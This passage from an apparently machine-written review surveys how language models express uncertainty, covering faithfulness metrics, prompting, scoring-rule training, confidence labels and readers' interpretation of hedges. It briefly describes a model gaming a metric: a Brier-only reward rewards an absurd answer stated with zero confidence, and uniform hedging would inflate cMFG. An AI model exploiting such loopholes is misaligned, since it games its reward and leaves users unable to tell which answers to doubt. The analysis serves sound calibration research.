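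Without an instruction to express uncertainty, none of the five Gemini and GPT models in the tests hedged, and their scores on PopQA and Natural Questions were between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. When the prompt also included worked examples, that model's score fell to 0.53.

### What prompting achieves

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and common-sense questions. It also changed the judging set-up. On a sample of hedged answers, the new set-up's decisiveness scores had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.21 for the original. Without an uncertainty instruction, the models' average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. The best of several simple prompts raised it to between 0.50 and 0.62, although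 choosing the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results inflates these figures.

Their own method uses a language model to write a system prompt for the model that answers. The prompt describes the answering model as good at telling when it is right (high "metacognitive sensitivity") and gives examples of hedging language. The table shows cMFG on PopQA. The middle column is for prompts that kept the hedging language but dropped the description.

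| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging language only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Half to three quarters of the gain came from the hedging language alone. People preferred the new answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

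These gains may say less about faithfulness than they seem to. If the confidences cover the whole range from 0 to 1, a writer that gives every answer the same decisiveness *d* has an expected cMFG of

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

cMFG is 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain, 0.71 for one that puts "probably" (*d* = 0.7) in every answer, and 0.75 for one that always sounds undecided. A model could therefore match the best scores in the table by hedging every answer equally, which would not help the user tell which answers to doubt. A developer who uses cMFG should also check that decisiveness rises with confidence across answers. Yona and colleagues checked this and found only a weak correlation, even for their best prompts.

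Liu and colleagues also report that two methods for making confidence match accuracy greatly reduced faithfulness. With a simple uncertainty instruction, four models scored 0.51–0.62. Adding SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant tokens, lowered the scores to 0.10–0.17, and adding FaR, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering, lowered them to 0.17–0.29. Wording alone cannot explain the whole drop, because even the worst possible wording scores at least 0.2 if all ten bins contain answers. Many of the bins must therefore have been empty, and the methods probably changed the measured confidences more than they changed the text.

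### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

A model might use "probably" differently from people and still use it consistently. The user could then learn what the word means from that model, or a program could translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker requirement of consistency on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by resampling, over all the sentences where the model used it. They treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase.

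The table gives some of the results. The first two columns show how far a phrase's average confidence was from the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase. The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' averages within a dataset, divided by their mean. The last column shows how closely the order of the phrases matched between datasets, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, another dataset | Spread between phrases | Rank correlation |
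|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, but its phrases also differ least in the confidence they express, which makes that confidence easier to predict. If its phrases had a mean confidence of 0.8, their standard deviation would be only 0.06. For most models, a phrase's average confidence rose with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so "probably" meant higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

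The high rank correlations come largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, a program could learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but little from which hedge it is. Knowing only whether an answer is hedged is still useful if the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong, since two levels of wording preserved 69% of the credit in the earlier example.

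The study also tested four models with a metacognitive prompt like the one in *MetaFaith*. The spread between phrases shrank for all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One would expect this if part of the gain in cMFG comes from hedging more answers in much the same way.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can go further than a prompt if its reward is a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. As mentioned earlier, the Brier score has this property, and a short calculation shows why. Let *c* be the stated confidence and let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected value of the reward −(*c* − *y*)² is

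$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the stated confidence, and the term before it is highest when *c* = *p*. With *p* = 0.695, a model that states 0.95 loses 0.065 on average compared with one that states 0.695. A model that exaggerates slightly loses very little, only 0.003 if it states 0.75.

Used alone, this reward has a loophole. The term −*p*(1 − *p*) is highest when *p* is 0 or 1, so a model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. A point for each right answer removes the incentive:

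$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y - (c-y)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model now does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

Early work pursued the same goal with supervised training. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but supervised training was easier to run on GPT-3. They trained the model to state its average accuracy on each type of arithmetic question. After training on addition and subtraction, its Brier score on questions with several right answers was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always giving the single confidence level that scored best on the training data. On multiplication and division it did no better than this constant (0.155 against 0.153). Labelling by question type also teaches the model to doubt "10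 × 10 = 100" because it gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

Later methods use the reward itself to train the model to state its confidence. One of them, RLCR, greatly reduced calibration error in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) also trains a model to answer and state its confidence together, but with a different kind of reinforcement learning that constrains its confidence behaviour. The model correctly answered 61.6% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA, compared with 54.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On xBench-DeepSearch, a set of research questions, its normalised ECE was 0.34, only slightly below Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36, although Yuan and colleagues call their result notably low.

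### Training for bad passages

A model trained without retrieval to state its confidence may still rely on whatever a search returns. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, each answering from three retrieved passages. The average ECE was above 0.4 for every model. When a controlled test added two passages supporting a wrong answer to one supporting the right answer, calibration became much worse, but the models' stated confidence stayed about the same.

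Their training method, also called NOVA, follows three rules:

- If the passages contradict one another, the model should fall back on what it learned in training, for both the answer and the confidence.
- Irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- If no passage helps, the model should again answer from memory.

To create training examples, Liu, Wang and colleagues had each model answer HotpotQA questions several times with these rules in its prompt. Some of the passages given with the questions were misleading, some were related but unhelpful, and some were irrelevant. Before answering, the model had to judge each passage and then the group as a whole. The researchers removed responses with wrong judgements or faulty reasoning about the rules, and kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score. Each model then trained on about 2,000 of these examples.

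The table shows ECE and AUROC averaged over four question sets. The middle column shows results for models trained on the same answers and confidences but without the reasoning about the passages.

| Model | Before training | Answers and confidences only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411, 0.605 | 0.353, 0.686 | 0.266, 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366, 0.730 | 0.315, 0.722 | 0.264, 0.768 |
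| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407, 0.657 | 0.440, 0.603 | 0.311, 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437, 0.654 | 0.517, 0.573 | 0.344, 0.723 |

NOVA lowered ECE by 10.9 percentage points on average, and the middle column suggests that the passage judgements were essential. NOVA also helped when the artificial passages were replaced with ones found by Contriever, a dense retriever, lowering average ECE from 0.49 to 0.30. But every ECE in the last column is still above 0.25, a level the paper cites as unsatisfactory.

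The way NOVA uses the Brier score may be part of the reason. NOVA picks a response after the outcome is known, rather than rewarding the model over many outcomes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, and two of its responses are correct, one with 70% confidence and the other with 100%. The second has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, so it becomes the training example, even though 70% matches the model's accuracy on such questions.

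The first rule can also discard evidence. In the running example, where passages A and B contradict each other, the model answers from memory and ignores the retriever's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This is sensible if the retriever's scores are worthless, as they often are, but not if they are calibrated. The rule also doesn't help after a best-guess hand-off, because the generator receives only passage A and can't detect the contradiction.

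### Faithful to the generator, wrong for the pipeline

Even a perfectly faithful writer can mislead the user. If the generator receives only passage A, about 19 of its 20 new answers will be "1987", giving a confidence of 0.95. The pipeline's end-to-end confidence is still 0.695 because passage A may be the wrong one. The table shows how three replies score against both figures.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Faithfulness to 0.95 | Match with 0.695 |
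|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1987." | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.695 |
| "It was almost certainly 1987." | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| "It was probably 1987." | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.995 |

The faithfulness measure gives its lowest score to the reply that describes the evidence best. Prompting or training a writer model to raise that score would make the final answer reflect the retriever's uncertainty less accurately.

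The developer can keep the formula and replace conf with the end-to-end figure, as the last column does. If the writer is trained with a scoring rule, the developer can do the equivalent by running the whole pipeline during training and rewarding the stated confidence according to whether the final answer is right. On a large set of questions like the running example, the writer would then score highest by stating about 0.7, even if it saw only passage A. But unless it also receives the retrieval score, it would state 0.7 for similar prompts whether the retriever gave passage A a 0.99 chance or 0.4.

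### Taking the choice of words away from the writer

Once a pipeline has an end-to-end confidence, from a sum over passages or a calibrator fitted to final answers, a program can add it to the written answer in one of three ways. The stage that writes the answer then does not have to set the level of confidence itself.

| Route | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Fixed table of phrases | "It was probably 1987." |
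| Separate field | "It was 1987." Confidence: 70% |
| A label on each claim | "The bridge opened in 1987 [70%]. It has four lanes [90%]." |

A phrase table assigns each range of probabilities a fixed wording. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 with an early version, which had five words from "lowest" to "highest", each covering a range of 0.2. If calibrated confidences are spread evenly over each range, replacing them with the midpoints worsens the Brier score by only 0.2²/12, or about 0.003. The table also gives each phrase the same meaning on every subject, which the models in the marker study could not do.

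The main difficulty is placing the phrase. A template such as "It was probably ___" works for a question with a short answer. In a paragraph, a program has to find the right claim and fit the phrase into its grammar, and a misplaced "probably" casts doubt on the wrong detail. If a language model inserts the phrase, the developer is relying on the writer again and has to check that the phrase is still there. A later rewrite can also remove it, which would be certainty inflation, so the program should insert or check the phrase after the last rewrite. Sharp boundaries are a smaller problem because, with ranges of 0.2, confidences of 0.79 and 0.81 get different words although the difference is probably noise.

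A separate field keeps the number out of the text, so rewriting the text cannot raise or lower it. This method also requires the fewest resources of the three. But the number is easily lost when a user copies only the reply into an email or a later program reads only the text. The text can also contradict the number, as when "It was definitely 1987" appears beside 70%.

A single confidence field also works poorly when an answer makes several claims. If the bridge's year has a 0.6 chance of being right and its number of lanes has a 0.9 chance, the chance that both are right is between 0.5 and 0.6. A reader who saw 55% beside the reply would doubt the number of lanes too much and could not tell that the year is the less certain claim.

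### Labels on the claims in a report

Labels on separate claims avoid that problem and suit long reports. They also take the most work, because every claim needs its own score and the developer needs a set of checked claims to calibrate the scores. Yuan and colleagues built an agent in 2026 that uses such labels. A planner divides a topic into sections. A research stage searches for each section with the model described above, which updates its confidence as it reads, and a writer completes the report. GPT-4o does the planning, writing and final review. In the finished text, a tag with a whole number follows a sentence or a short group of sentences. Yuan and colleagues treat scores above 6 as high confidence and below 4 as low.

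The score reflects how well the evidence found so far supports a conclusion. Yuan and colleagues say it does not try to estimate the probability that the final answer is right, so an 8 does not mean 80%. The ECE of 0.34 comes from separate research questions, so it does not show how often the report's claims scored 8 are right, or whether they are right more often than those scored 3.

Their sample report, on the investment methods of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, has several problems that any system of labels would have to solve. The introduction has no tags. It cites Buffett's investment in Coca-Cola as an example of his method, but the passage about the same investment in the body ends with the tag 3, a warning that someone who reads only the introduction won't see.

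It is also unclear how much text a tag covers. The score of 3 follows three sentences, which give the date and price of the purchase, Buffett's reasons for it, and Coca-Cola's share of his company's portfolio. The date is easy to verify, but the reasons are a matter of interpretation, so one score can hardly suit both.

Even the system's designers misread the tags. In their discussion of the report, they attribute high confidence to Duan's 63.33% holding in Apple and to Buffett's principle of investing in companies with lasting advantages, such as Coca-Cola. The tags are 6 for the Apple holding, 5 for the principle and 3 for Coca-Cola, none of which counts as high under the designers' own thresholds.

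A label can also stop matching its text when the agent's last stage reviews and revises the draft. Suppose the research stage scores "The bridge opened in 1987" at 0.7, and the reviewer changes the sentence to "The bridge opened in 1987 and was the first in the region to have four lanes". The label is still 0.7, but it now appears to cover a claim that no stage has scored. If the reviewer corrected the year to 1991, the old label would be attached to a different answer. The same can happen to a confidence score in a separate field.

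To prevent this, a pipeline can store each score with the exact claim it belongs to, then compare that claim with the text after the last edit. The score still applies if only the wording has changed, but if the meaning has changed, the pipeline has to score the claim again or remove the label. Telling these cases apart usually takes another language model, which can make mistakes, so it is simplest to score the claims after all editing is finished.

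## How readers interpret stated confidence

The last hand-off in a pipeline is from the text to the reader. Someone who reads "It was probably 1987" has to turn "probably" back into a degree of belief, then decide whether to use the answer, check it or ignore it. Either step can still go wrong, even if every earlier stage preserved a confidence of 0.695.

### The numbers people attach to words

Readers disagree widely about what probability words mean. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) describes an early survey in which Kent asked 23 intelligence officers what numbers they attached to phrases from intelligence reports, and their answers varied. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), Willems, Albers and Smeets asked 881 people about 29 phrases and found a large spread among both statisticians and non-statisticians.

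*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that the middle half of responses for the word "likely" in one older study ran from 0.55 to 0.85. If the responses follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.22. Even if readers recover the intended probability on average, a spread of that size adds 0.22², or about 0.05, to the Brier score of their beliefs. Rounding the probabilities to a five-word phrase table adds only about 0.003.

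Most of this loss is in calibration. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) reviews earlier research and reports that people are somewhat consistent in how they order the phrases, even though they attach different numbers to them. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 55% will usually still rank it below "very likely". That order is enough for deciding which of two answers to check first, but not for acting only on answers with at least an 80% chance of being right.

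Readers also tend to interpret strong probability phrases as closer to 50% than the writer intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses phrases with defined probabilities in its reports, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. According to Fordham University, 223 volunteers who interpreted sentences from those reports usually took the phrases as less extreme than the scientists intended. Budescu (2016), who led that research, warns that writers who underestimate how much interpretations vary create "an illusion of communication".

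Readers who have a table that converts phrases to probabilities still often interpret the phrases in their own way. In tests with IPCC sentences, printing the probability range next to the phrase made interpretations more consistent and closer to the official meaning. A pipeline with a phrase table could do the same by writing "It was probably 1987 (about 70%)".

Even when confidence is given as a number, readers may not know what it is a probability of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and showed them designs with labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched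 between interpretations during the interview. A label that names the event, such as "70% chance that 1987 is the right year", would rule out most of these misreadings.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Many answers state no confidence, so readers have to judge it from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well they do this. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers with explanations written by a language model, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

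In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, the prompt made the explanations include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. To simulate a system whose wording matches its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the two agreed. The table gives ECE and AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right.

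| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104, 0.751 | 0.264, 0.589 | 0.150, 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154, 0.746 | 0.291, 0.602 | 0.225, 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141, 0.781 | 0.165, 0.593 | 0.111, 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers' calibration error came mainly from trusting the models too much. Wording the explanations to match the models' confidence, using three levels, closed between 35% and 65% of the gap between readers and token probabilities in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

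The matched figures are somewhat optimistic because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between the three levels to give the best results on the same ratings they reported. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all possible cut-offs gives an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, which preserves a little more than half of the improvement.

The choice of questions may also exaggerate readers' overconfidence. The researchers sampled questions across the whole range of model confidence, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 85% on a larger trivia sample to 63% in the experiment. A reader with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would therefore have seemed overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM2, where readers' error was largest, because its accuracy was about the same on the full set and the sample (51% and 50%).

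Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest replies contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across all three models, the average AUROC was 0.54 for readers of the long explanations and 0.57 for readers of the shortest replies. A writer stage that pads an answer can therefore raise the reader's confidence even if it preserves every hedge.

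Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

This is what one would expect if participants had no better source of answers, because confidence information is much more useful to a reader who has a good alternative to accepting an answer. Suppose a reader knows the exact probability that each answer is right, and that it is 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 or 0.30, each on a fifth of the questions, as in the discussion of abstention. Accepting every answer gives 66% accuracy. A reader whose own guesses are right a third of the time should overrule only the answers at 0.30, which raises accuracy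 to just under 67%. But suppose the reader can look up the truth, with a loss of 0.2 for each lookup and 1 for each error. Applying Chow's rule then lowers the average loss per question from 0.34 to 0.16, as it did for the abstaining system.

### Hedges and reliance

Experiments that measured reliance mostly contradict the objection that users ignore hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, people decided whether to rely on answers that began with different phrases. Only 4% relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 64% for "I believe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, chance could explain the difference between "pretty sure" (52%) and "fairly sure" (68%), but not the difference between "not sure" and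 "certain".

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect accuracy. They gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Participants could also consult other sources. When the system hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to less reliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. These results don't establish whether impersonal hedges have an effect or whether the two wordings differ.

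Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. People's accuracy probably rose because the hedges made them more cautious in general, which helps when a system makes many mistakes and the reader has other sources. Random hedges in the answers of a system that is nearly always right would mostly waste the reader's time. The experiment shows that readers respond to hedges, but it did not measure how much they would gain from hedges placed on the answers most likely to be wrong.

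*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedged and unhedged descriptions in a task where people accepted or rejected an AI system's moves on a board. Hedging lowered the system's apparent confidence by 27.3 points and the acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, though the second result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049). It also made people better at telling right moves from wrong ones, by 15.9 points. In another comparison, letting people see the board improved their decisions without changing how confident the system seemed. People given hedged descriptions decided about as well as people who could see the board.

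Reward models and human preference data penalise hedges, but Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure, and one saw a low-confidence label as a sign of honesty. In their survey of 1,000 regular AI users in the United States, 79% considered this information important for health questions, but one of the least common ways of checking an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. None of this evidence measures whether hedges help people make better decisions, which they may do by making a wrong answer less appealing.

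### Experiments on confidence displays

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. The answer was either right or wrong. It appeared on its own or with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence.

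Across all displays that stated confidence, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The differences between displays disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

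These results are weaker evidence against confidence displays than they seem. A display is meant to help people before they know the truth, so its effect should disappear once they know it. The comparison of display types also averages high and low confidence, so a display that raised trust in one case and lowered it equally in the other would look the same as no display. Participants rated a screenshot and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured impressions rather than reliance. Still, the small effect of high versus low confidence suggests that a label under an answer may do little on its own.

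After participants learned the truth, their trust fell by 0.57 points if the display had shown high confidence and by 0.41 points if it had shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that conservative indicators may be preferable. But understating confidence would make the number wrong for readers who take it literally. If errors would be serious, it is better to keep the number calibrated and require higher confidence before acting on an answer.

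More detailed displays do not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web or follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

- A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers, without raising their agreement with the model.
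- A diagram with a score for each step of the argument had the same two effects, and people also did less checking outside the tool.
- Shading on individual words, based on token probabilities, made people agree with the model more often.

No display reliably improved accuracy, but the questions were hard and each group had only about 48 people, so the study could have missed a modest gain. The study also cannot isolate the effect of detail, because each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different graphic. Agreement may have increased because most words in a fluent answer have high token probabilities even if the answer is wrong, and readers may take unshaded text as verified. The reduction in outside checking suggests that people may treat a detailed uncertainty display as a substitute for evidence.

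Highlighting worked better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). People who used a language model for search relied too much on its answers when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped users detect errors and make better decisions. Whether the marks fall on the errors probably matters more than the use of colour. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept examples in which the model was overconfident in a wrong answer, because current methods often behave this way.

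Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct responses. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises similar experiments, in which marking uncertain words often slowed users down and did not consistently help them rely on the system only when it was right.

### What a reader can act on

A probability helps a reader decide whether to check an answer, but the reader also needs to know the reason for the doubt to decide how to check it. A reader who knows that one source gives 1987 and another gives 1991 can compare the two sources. If the doubt comes from a weak search, the reader would do better to look elsewhere.

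Some evidence suggests that material readers can inspect is useful. In the 308-person experiment reported in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A visible inconsistency can thus serve as a warning, and a writer stage that edits it out removes that warning.

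In the one direct test, explaining why an AI system was uncertain did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions or their self-reported reliance on the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared these explanations with explanations of the system's verdict and with no explanation. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78, respectively. People were, however, less confident when the system stated less certainty. These measures would not show whether the explanations changed what people chose to check, which is the main benefit one would expect from knowing the reason for a doubt.

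Warren and colleagues' experiment is the broadest direct comparison of confidence and sources, and which format did best depended on the measure. Source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence scored highest for giving people enough information to judge the answer (3.50, against 3.34 for the speech bubble). Source icons alone left a better overall impression than the speech bubble or the percentage. Neither result shows that these formats would help people make better decisions.

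In that experiment, the sentences expressing doubt also suggested what the user should do next. In the plant-care example, the chatbot said few sources gave the same instructions and advised the user to check a gardening resource. Because this advice always appeared with source icons and an expression of doubt, the experiment can't show whether the advice itself helped. A cleaner test would give every reader the same answer and the same probability, add the advice for half of them, and record whether those readers follow it and how often each group's final answers are right.
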